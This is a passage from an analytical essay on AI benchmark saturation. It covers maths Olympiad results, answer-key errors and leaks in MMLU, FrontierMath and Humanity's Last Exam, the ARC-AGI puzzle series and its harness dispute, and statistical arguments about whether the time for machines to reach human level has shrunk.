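The company Harmonic describes its system in *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025). Harmonic published the proofs but not the software. ByteDance Seed (2025) reports that Seed Prover took three days to earn its 30 points and completed the proofs of the first five problems only after the competition.

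At the July 2026 contest in Shanghai, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company RedNote, earned all 42 points. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that RedNote promised to open-source the model "in the near future", which is too late to meet the rule. Huawei also announced a perfect score. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, states that only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores, that the companies received the problems after the students had finished, and that RedNote said it had allowed no human help.

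Lean users argued about the challenge's rules as soon as Google announced its gold-medal result. One suggested relaxing them because they had never been official. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, objected that nobody may waive agreed criteria after the event. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on the challenge's committee, wrote in the same discussion that the intent was "absolutely to demand" both theorem provers and open-source methods.

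Buzzard should know what the committee meant, but on its page the committee calls the rules "only a preliminary proposal" and requires Lean only to remove ambiguity about scoring. The official judges removed that ambiguity in 2025. The best single figure for an Olympiad gold is therefore five years and ten months, from September 2019 to July 2025. The version requiring Lean and open-source software is a separate, censored case, still unmet after seven years and three months. That version still matters because outsiders could not rerun the systems that won.

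The AIMO Prize, a separate fund, offers $5 million for the first gold-level model, but the model must enter a competition that the prize's organisers have approved.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so Lee puts the highest legitimate score at around 93%. A model that scored much higher would have to reproduce the mistakes, which would suggest that it had seen the answers. The experts scored 89.8%, so models could legitimately beat them by only about three points.

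FrontierMath had more errors than Epoch AI had assumed. Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% as a precaution, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The second version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. On Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven.

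A flawless mathematician could therefore have lost up to 38% of the points on the old Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% was probably too low for the same reason, and the jump to 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 in June overstates how fast models improved. The correction may also have favoured the models slightly, because reviewing problems where models disagree with the answer key finds errors that lowered their scores more easily than errors that raised them. Epoch had people check the flagged problems, which limits this risk.

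Humanity's Last Exam also has errors in its answer key. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse judged that published evidence contradicted 29% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers later put the error rate in biology, chemistry and health at about 18%. If the whole exam had that error rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%.

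Leaked answers can raise scores. MMLU and MATH have been online with their answers for years. FrontierMath is mostly private, but OpenAI paid for it and received many of the problems and solutions, including those for 28 of the 48 private problems in the first Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI held and 55% of those it did not. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant. On the easier tiers, the model did somewhat better on the problems OpenAI held, but that difference was not significant either. Claude Fable 5.1's 87.8% on the corrected Tier 4 is also reassuring, because Anthropic does not have OpenAI's access to the problems.

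Web search creates a subtler kind of leak. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. The rules allowed the search, and mathematicians also search the literature, but the problem was easier than its author had thought. The Olympiad largely avoids these difficulties by setting new problems every year.

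### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | Date made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH at 12.7% in June 2022 | 2021 | 50.3% |
| MMLU at 57.1% in June 2022 | 2021 | 67.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025: 8% chance (Christiano), over 16% (Yudkowsky) | Early 2022 | Gold level in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath to resist for several years at least | November 2024 | 97.6% on Tier 4 after 22 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam plausibly above 50% by the end of 2025 | January 2025 | 44.7% in April 2026 |
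| Tier 4 at 90% or more by the end of 2026: 4% chance | May 2026 | 97.6% in September 2026 |

The two Olympiad forecasts come from a public bet, described in *AI achieves silver medal standard*, between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though neither thought gold was likely. Few mathematicians had expected such results so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

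The FrontierMath forecast is from Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist whom Epoch consulted before the release. He thought the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". Tao was describing problems that nearly always need a specialist, and his forecast would have looked sound for the first year. The 4% is from a prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. Errors in the old answer key made a score of 90% impossible, which partly excuses the traders, but the market's rules said that a corrected version of comparable difficulty would count.

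Humanity's Last Exam is the exception. Its makers thought that models might pass 50% within a year, but Lee reports that the leading model was still at 44.7% in April 2026. They may have overcorrected after just watching models overtake other tests. Faulty questions probably also slowed the rise in scores.

### Is the classic test finished?

In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that test-makers could no longer combine four features their tests usually had: the questions are pure text, a computer can easily mark the answers, an expert can finish a task within hours, and experts do better than machines.

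Some of the alternatives are cheap. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40%, while people seemed to need well under half an hour to do the task. Other options are longer tasks, such as writing a compiler as good as the ones programmers use, and work that only a person can judge. For work that needs a human judge, Epoch suggests using existing contests, as happened at the Olympiad, where judges marked machine proofs by the same standards as the students'.

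Four months later, GPT-6 Astra's score on Tier 4 supported the argument for mathematics. Models still miss at least a third of Humanity's Last Exam, an apparent counterexample because it is mostly text and quick to mark. This is partly because its questions cover far more fields than anyone knows, so no single expert could finish it in hours. Its answer key accounts for some of the remaining gap. Models also still fail some trick questions. Epoch found that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed one item from a test of school arithmetic, though people get it wrong too.

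Test-makers can also drop the requirement that people outperform machines, and ask easily marked questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 mathematical problems, all still open in August 2026, with proofs to be checked in Lean.

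## The ARC-AGI puzzles, 2019 to 2026

The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be hard only for machines. They need almost no knowledge, unlike Humanity's Last Exam, which is hard because nobody knows enough to answer all of it. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in November 2019. He and his colleagues designed the second and third to resist the methods that had beaten earlier versions. Version 1 stood for five years, version 2 for 14½ months at most, and version 3 for just over five months.

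All three versions of ARC-AGI are based on one author's idea, so the series is the closest thing in this history to a controlled comparison. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 85% threshold used for version 1 was only set in 2024. Counting from then, version 1 stood for six months instead of five years.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how well it performs a task it has practised. He founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that he wanted to prevent the memorising that had helped machines become superhuman at games like Go. Each puzzle is therefore different and comes with too few examples for a program to pick up statistical patterns. Solvers need only basic ideas, such as what counts as an object.

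A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented miniature, one cell wide:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | green, blank, blank, red | green, green, red, red |
| Example 2 | blue, four blanks, yellow | three blue, three yellow |
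| Test | an upright strip: purple at the top, four blanks, orange at the bottom | ? |

The first example fits a rule that each colour spreads by one cell, but in the second example both colours spread by two. A better guess is that the colours spread until they meet. The test strip is upright, unlike the strips in the examples, so the solver must also assume that direction doesn't matter. The answer is three purple cells above three orange ones.

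People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for version 2.

### Version 1: five years or six months

The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

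In June 2024 Chollet and Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with over $1 million in prizes and a grand prize for a score of 85%. That year's best method, *test-time training*, adjusts a network's weights for each puzzle. It reached 53.5%.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle. A person would have charged around $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and it later released a different version. Chollet still called the result a genuine breakthrough. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, and he argued that no amount of extra computing would have let GPT-4 match its scores.

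o3's result passed 85% but won no grand prize, because it was far too expensive for the contest and o3 was not open source. Version 1 stood for five years and one month, counted from the puzzles' release. Release is the better starting point, and it is also the one used for ImageNet and SQuAD. But much of that time passed before anyone had offered substantial money or built a reasoning model.

### Version 2: the same grids with longer rules

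Version 2, announced on 24 March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, with rules that interact or apply in sequence. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles first, to make sure humans could solve them all. Chollet had expected o3 to score under 30% even with a lot of computing power.

By 25 December 2025, a system from the start-up Poetiq, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had reached 75% on the public puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) gives the average human tester's score as 60%, so version 2 lasted nine months if the bar is the average person. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on 9 June 2026, so the 85% line stood for at most 14½ months.

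The foundation believes that leading models beat the first two versions partly by training on imitation puzzles. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, until few private puzzles are new to it. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which identified colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta. ARC uses the same colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The quotation is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, much of which is public, but weak evidence that it had trained on millions of imitations.

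### Version 3: games without instructions

Version 3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, 110 of them private. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The designers banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also made the private games unlike the public ones, so that practice on imitations of the public ones would help less.

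The score depends on the number of actions. For each level a machine completes, it earns

S = (h/a)²,

where h is the human baseline, a is the number of actions the machine took, and S cannot exceed 1.15. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight: in a five-level game, the levels count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. Suppose the baselines for the first three levels are 10, 20 and 30 actions, and a machine takes 10, 40 and 30 before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 1, and its score for the game is (1 + 0.5 + 3)/15, or 30%.

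To set human baselines, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on their first encounter. At launch, the baseline for each level was set by the second-best player. Three weeks later, the foundation switched to the median player among those who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the old rule a lucky run could set the baseline. The change raised scores by only about half a point.

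ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%. This means that some people can finish every game, but most individuals score well below 100%. In the foundation's records for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next generation of models most often failed by correctly noticing what a key did to an object, then basing a wrong theory of the whole game on it.

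### The harness dispute

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a record at the time. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics scored so low, and blamed the test software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on *compaction*, which summarises old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

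The foundation had wanted to test models without a purpose-built harness because one can add human insight. In one early trial, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) later had models write each game's rules as a program and test them. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reported nearly full marks on the public games. Public scores mean little here, though, because the foundation itself released a harness that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

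In reply to OpenAI, Chollet accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue".

ARC Prize now reports two scores. With its *Standard* harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the *Provider Adapter*, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and can use compaction. These are scores on the private games:

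| Date in 2026 | Model | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

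The foundation published its analysis of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If results with the Provider Adapter count, version 3 had stood for five months and nine days by then. If only results with the Standard harness count, version 3 is a censored case, still open after more than eight months. The leading model also depends on this choice, with Claude Fable 5.2 ahead on the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on the Provider Adapter.

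The September date is the better one. The bar the foundation declared in March was matching human efficiency on unfamiliar games, and the human testers could remember their thinking from the previous move. The March rules also allowed tools that a company runs behind its own interface. The case for the Standard harness is that it treats all companies alike, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that a future general intelligence should manage with notes alone. That demand is reasonable but stricter than the one the human testers faced. If the bar were the average tester's estimated 48%, GPT-6 Astra would have met it in September with either harness.

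Memory alone doesn't explain the jump, because GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same settings in July and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected machines to still need more exploration than people even once the machines could finish the games. Machines are still far more expensive than people, but the score ignores computing costs. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas a human attempt cost about $13.

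### The contest results of December 2026

None of these commercial models could enter the ARC Prize contest, because entries run without internet access and winners must publish their code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

The foundation announced the results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the version 2 track with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24%, and that four teams passed 85%. Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Tufa Labs won the version 3 track with 72.56%, and no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize for that version.

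Two years earlier, o3 had cost about $4,560 per puzzle when it passed 85% on the easier version 1. Chen's system passed 85% on version 2 at roughly a ten-thousandth of that cost per puzzle.

Much of the gain came from open language models that contestants could download. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that fit a 176-billion-parameter model onto four modest graphics chips. Several copies of the model write programs to reproduce a puzzle's examples, and another copy checks and revises their answers. In the games, the model keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. The entry scored 87.22% on version 2 and 75.56% on version 3 on the public leaderboards, which use different test items from the final ranking. Frieder attributes the entry's performance to many small choices rather than any single one.

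### How controlled is the comparison?

| Version and conditions | Start | End | Standing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, any cost | Release, November 2019 | o3, December 2024 | 5 years 1 month |
| 1, any cost | ARC Prize, June 2024 | o3, December 2024 | 6 months |
| 2, any model | March 2025 | Claude Fable 5 at the latest, June 2026 | 14½ months at most |
| 2, contest rules | March 2025 | Entries closed, November 2026 | 19 months |
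| 3, Provider Adapter | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5 months |
| 3, Standard harness | March 2026 | Open, best 81.2% | Over 8 months |
| 3, contest rules | March 2026 | Open, best 72.56% | Over 8 months |

The steep fall in the headline figures, from 61 months for version 1 to 14½ for version 2 and 5 for version 3, depends on when the count for version 1 starts. Counting from the prize that set its 85% bar gives 6 months instead of 61, which leaves no clear trend across the three versions. Version 3's figure rises to 13½ months if counted from July 2025, when the foundation released three sample games.

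The main difference between the versions is that version 1 stood until reasoning models were invented, while versions 2 and 3 came out when such models already existed. Effort also grew, with prizes rising from $20,000 in a 2020 contest to $2 million in 2026. The series is good evidence that, once reasoning models existed, even a carefully redesigned test lasted little more than a year, but it is much weaker evidence that machines will meet the next new kind of test as quickly.

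### The moving bar

The foundation said at launch that a full score on version 3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", or artificial general intelligence. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It repeated the caveat after GPT-6 Astra's result, arguing that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals. Chollet had made the same point about version 1 in 2024, when o3 was still failing some very easy puzzles.

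The foundation more or less admits in its own paper that the bar keeps moving, describing the gap between machines and people as "definitionally a moving target". But each version has its own bar, so new versions don't change how long the old ones stood. In 2024 Chollet also named a stopping point, saying that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is consistent with releasing new versions, but no single result could ever meet it, so nobody can time it as a challenge.

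ARC-AGI-4 is planned for early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether machines can create genuinely new ideas. Ordinary people can't do that on demand either. If they can't do the new tasks, a low machine score would no longer show the gap between people and machines that Chollet described in 2024.

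## Whether the time to human level has shrunk

The raw dates suggest that the time to human level has shrunk greatly. In the table below, the nine challenges declared before 2015 stood for a median of 21 years, compared with 19½ months for the 12 declared since then that machines have already met. Much of this difference, but probably not all, comes from the way people count.

| Challenge | Declared | Met | Standing time |
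|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, world champion | 1957 | 1997 | 39½ years |
| ARPA speech programme | 1971 | 1976 | 5 years |
| Go, Ing Prize | 1985 | 2016 | 31 years |
| Diplomacy with conversation, top tenth | 1988 | 2022 | 34 years |
| Switchboard phone calls | 1992–93 | 2016 or 2017 | About 24 years |
| Poker with several players | 1998 | 2019 | 21 years |
| StarCraft, professional level | 2003 | 2019 | 16 years |
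| ImageNet | 2009 | 2015 | 6 years |
| Winograd sentences | 2011 | 2019 | 8 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | 2018 | 28 months |
| Dota 2, 17 heroes | 2017 | 2019 | 20 months |
| Dota 2, all heroes | 2017 | Open | Over 9 years |
| GLUE | 2018 | 2019 | 15 months |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | 2019 | 9 months |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 2020 | 19 months |
| Olympiad gold | 2019 | 2025 | 5 years 10 months |
| Olympiad gold, in Lean and open source | 2019 | Open | Over 7 years |
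| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 2024 | 5 years 1 month |
| MMLU | 2020 | 2023 | 39 months |
| MATH | 2021 | 2024 | 42 months |
| GPQA | 2023 | 2024 | 10 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 2026 | 14½ months at most |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | 2026 | 5 months |

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are missing because neither has an agreed human score for machines to match.

### The chart behind the claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*. They wrote that machines once took decades to pass the human score on a benchmark but now do so "within just a few years" on newer ones. Their evidence was a chart of popular benchmarks, each rescaled so that all of them fit on one axis:

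scaled score = (X − human) / |start − human|,

where X is a machine's score and "start" is the best machine score in the paper that introduced the test. Every test therefore begins at −1 and reaches human level at 0. On SQuAD 2.0, the best program at release scored 66.3 and people scored 89.5. BERT's 83.1, four months later, becomes −6.4/23.2, or −0.28, so BERT had closed nearly three-quarters of the gap.

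The rescaling hides the size of the initial gap. The first models tested on SuperGLUE scored about 20 points below people, and the first tested on MATH scored 83 points below the medallist, but both would start at −1. A steep line may therefore reflect either fast progress or a small initial gap.

When Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in 2023 for the company Contextual AI, using newer language tests, they did not find that the times kept getting shorter. The new curves were slightly less steep than those for GLUE and SuperGLUE, which the team attributed to harder tests and to models having to answer with few or no practice examples. In the table, too, MMLU and MATH each stood for more than three years, longer than any of the four reading and language tests released between 2016 and 2019.

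They also wrote that models matched the human score faster on SuperGLUE than on GLUE, but counted from each benchmark's release, SuperGLUE took longer, at 19 months compared with 15. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives a similar figure for SuperGLUE, "within eighteen months".

Kiela and colleagues did not think machines had reached human ability in language. Models that scored over 90% on two standard entailment tests scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds of ANLI, a test for which people had deliberately written items that fooled earlier models. Their platform, Dynabench, collects more questions of this kind.

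### Thousands of benchmarks, without human scores

A chart of popular tests could be misleading if those tests are unusual. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, looked at 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from the public database Papers With Code. Only about half had results from three or more dates, so the rest showed hardly any progress that could be timed.

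They then used a clustering program to sort 1,079 record curves, from 654 benchmarks, by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then flat | 378 | 35% |
| Flat, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues concluded that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation, especially recent ones. But a benchmark's score curve can flatten because machines have reached the ceiling, because existing methods can't raise scores further, or because researchers have lost interest, and the curve alone doesn't show which. More than a fifth of the curves were flat for a while and then rose sharply.

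The study can't date human-level performance either, because most of the benchmarks had no reliable human score. Ott and colleagues instead measured each improvement as a share of the total improvement so far:

r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record).

If the records on a test run 50, 60, 75 and 80, the three improvements are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 of the total gain. These shares always add up to 1, whether the latest record is far above human level or far below it.

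The database also held only about a third of all record results, by the researchers' own estimate. And a curve needed at least five entries spread over at least a year, which excluded the tests that matter most for the claim, those that machines had finished within months.

### Young and old tests in one snapshot

Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 language benchmarks of different ages, most of them drawn from 61 reports by AI developers. They recorded the five best scores on each benchmark and counted it as saturated if its saturation index was at least 0.7. Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old.

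The difference is not statistically significant. If the benchmarks were split evenly into three age groups of 20, a gap of 11.6 percentage points would amount to two or three benchmarks. However, a second analysis considered several benchmark properties together, and age had one of the most consistent effects, so there may well be some real relationship.

The gap is surprisingly small. Suppose that the younger benchmarks are a year old on average and that all benchmarks saturate at the same constant rate. If 57.1% are still unsaturated after one year, then about 6% (0.571⁵) should be unsaturated after five. The actual share among the older benchmarks was 45.5%.

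One explanation is that new benchmarks saturate much faster than the old ones did at the same age, which would support the claim that times have shrunk. At least three other explanations fit equally well:

- Benchmarks may differ greatly in difficulty. If about half saturate quickly and the others hardly ever do, the share will level off near one half.
- Saturated benchmarks may have dropped out of the sample. Akhtar and colleagues required up-to-date results, and a benchmark taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them. Companies tend to stop reporting a test once everyone does well on it, as they have with MMLU.
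- Newer benchmarks may be smaller, and the index rises when a test has few items. If the leader scores 90% and the fifth model 80%, the index is 0.02 on a test of 10,000 items and 0.67 on a test of 100.

The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, because they show which benchmarks were saturated at one moment, not when each became saturated. Older benchmarks have had longer to saturate, so the figures are weak evidence that the time to human level has shrunk, and no evidence against it.

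The index also doesn't measure when machines reached human level. On GPQA's Diamond questions, the five best models in Akhtar and colleagues' data scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, which gives an index of at least 0.8. Models had already passed the experts in 2024, and the best score has kept rising. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, had an index of 0.99 even though its leading scores were only about 79%.

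A benchmark can also remain useful after some models score above its intended range. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a test of knowledge about Taiwan whose designers aimed for scores between 46.9% and 74.6%, based on the models available on 24 August 2026. By 14 October, only 29 of the 108 models on its leaderboard scored in that range, and 22 scored above it. But scores ranged from 0 to 91.6%, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

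### Counting only the challenges already met

The median of 19½ months for recent challenges leaves out the ones that machines haven't met. The resulting truncation bias can make the time to human level appear to have shrunk when it hasn't changed.

Suppose that challenges always take five years on average, and that at any moment an open challenge has the same chance of being met soon, however old it is. The standing times then follow an exponential distribution. The share still open after c years is

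q = e^(−c/5).

After three years, q is 0.549, so machines have met 45% of the challenges. Call the average time for those m. The other 55% have already stood for three years and, because their chances never change, will stand for another five on average, making eight in all. The two groups together must average five years:

5 = (1 − q) × m + q × (c + 5).

With c = 3, this becomes 5 = 0.451m + 0.549 × 8, so m is 1.35 years. With c = 20, q is only 0.018, and m is 4.6 years. If we count only the challenges already met, the average time is about 70% shorter for those declared three years ago than for those declared 20 years ago, even though the average for all challenges is the same in both groups.

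The bias is even worse for hard challenges. If the true average were 30 years instead of five, the challenges met within the first three years would still average 1.48 years, hardly different from 1.35. An average taken over the successes is therefore almost useless for judging how hard recent challenges are. The share that machines have met is much more informative, because after three years it would be 45% with a true average of five years and under 10% with a true average of 30.

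A better test is whether machines met each challenge within five years, since every challenge declared by the end of 2021 has now had about that long. Machines met one of the nine challenges in the table from before 2015 within five years, the ARPA speech programme, and seven of the 11 from 2015 to 2021. The same type of network met GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE, and counting those three as a single success changes the later figure to five of nine.

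Truncation bias can't explain this difference, since all the challenges had the same amount of time to be met. Fame might explain some of it, because people remember an old challenge partly for how long it stood, and they have probably forgotten many that programs met quickly in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Tests aimed just beyond current machines

In 1957, Simon and Newell set beating the world chess champion as a target without checking how far machines were from doing it. Modern test-makers usually check this, as Wang and colleagues did with SuperGLUE. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which test designers know what models can do and laboratories then optimise their models for the tests.

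How long a challenge stands depends on how far machines are from meeting it at the start and on how fast they improve. If they start closer, they will meet it sooner even if progress is no faster. An analysis of robot control programs, published on 30 November 2026, comes closest to separating the two factors.

In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) combined 395,092 trials of 44 programs on four simulated benchmarks, in which robot arms do tasks such as stacking bowls. They rated programs and tasks on a single Elo scale. A program is expected to succeed half the time on a task with the same rating as its own, and 91% of the time on a task rated 400 points lower. They counted a benchmark as saturated once the best program was expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of its tasks.

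| Benchmark | Released | Time to saturation |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | 12 months at most |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | May 2024 | 7 months |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | May 2024 | 21 months |
| RoboTwin 2.0, plain scenes | June 2025 | None, saturated at release |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | June 2025 | 16 months |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | Open, forecast at 14 months |

These times show no clear downward trend, although progress has become much faster. The best program gained about 70 points a year before June 2026 and has gained about 730 a year since. A gap of 365 points would take over five years to close at the old rate and six months at the new one. Raw scores have also risen faster. On RoboTwin's randomised scenes, the best average score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026.

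Test-makers partly offset this progress by setting harder tasks. The typical difficulty of a new benchmark rose by about 370 points a year. The forecast date for RoboDojo may be too late, because the analysis leaves out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65% in November, when the best program in the analysis had 42%.

None of these times is how long machines took to reach human level. The top-rated program succeeded in 52% of its attempts to pour balls into a vase, and most people would hardly ever fail at that task.

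Fast progress alone doesn't shorten the time that challenges stand. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an estimate from the research group METR that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace held, a test with tasks eight times longer than systems could manage at its release would stand for three doublings, or about 21 months, regardless of when it was released. For standing times to keep falling, progress has to accelerate or test-makers have to set challenges closer to what systems can already do.

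*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends making tests hard enough that the best models start at between 0.1% and 10%. But a low starting score is little guarantee that a test will last. Models started at 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, which stood for five months, and at 43.9% on MMLU, which stood for 39 months. On Epoch AI's podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski said that models had mastered many of the early tasks in his programming benchmark, MirrorCode, before its release.

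### Lower human bars

The older challenges mostly required a machine to match champions or professionals, but several of the short times since 2016 measure how long a machine took to match crowdworkers who were new to the task. This difference makes the recent challenges seem to have been met faster, and cases with more than one human baseline show by how much.

| Challenge | Lower bar | Higher bar |
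|---|---|---|
| Chess, from 1957 | Average tournament player, 9 years | World champion, 39½ years |
| MATH | Student who disliked mathematics, 15 months | Olympiad medallist, 42 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester, 9 months | 85%, 14½ months at most |

The chess challenge would have stood for nine years if programs had only had to match an ordinary club player. That is a fairer comparison with GLUE's 15 months than the famous figure of nearly 40 years. It removes most of the difference, but nine years is still about seven times as long.

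A higher standard does not always take much longer to meet. In image recognition, AI Impacts estimates that machines took only three years to get from the level of untrained humans to that of trained humans.

Weak baselines may also matter less when scores are rising quickly. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* reports that the human score on GLUE had fallen to 23rd place on the leaderboard. With so many systems above it, a somewhat higher human baseline would probably have delayed machines reaching human level by months rather than years.

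### Which clock to use

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross compared how long each of six well-known advances took after its main algorithm was published with how long it took after its main dataset became available.

| Advance | Year | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
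| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese | 2005 | 17 | Under 1 |
| IBM's Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet on ImageNet | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The average wait for human-level performance is about 18 years from the algorithm and under three from the dataset. Wissner-Gross concluded that a lack of data had held AI back. Over these two decades, the waits got longer when measured from the algorithm and showed no trend when measured from the dataset, so neither measure is evidence that they were shrinking.

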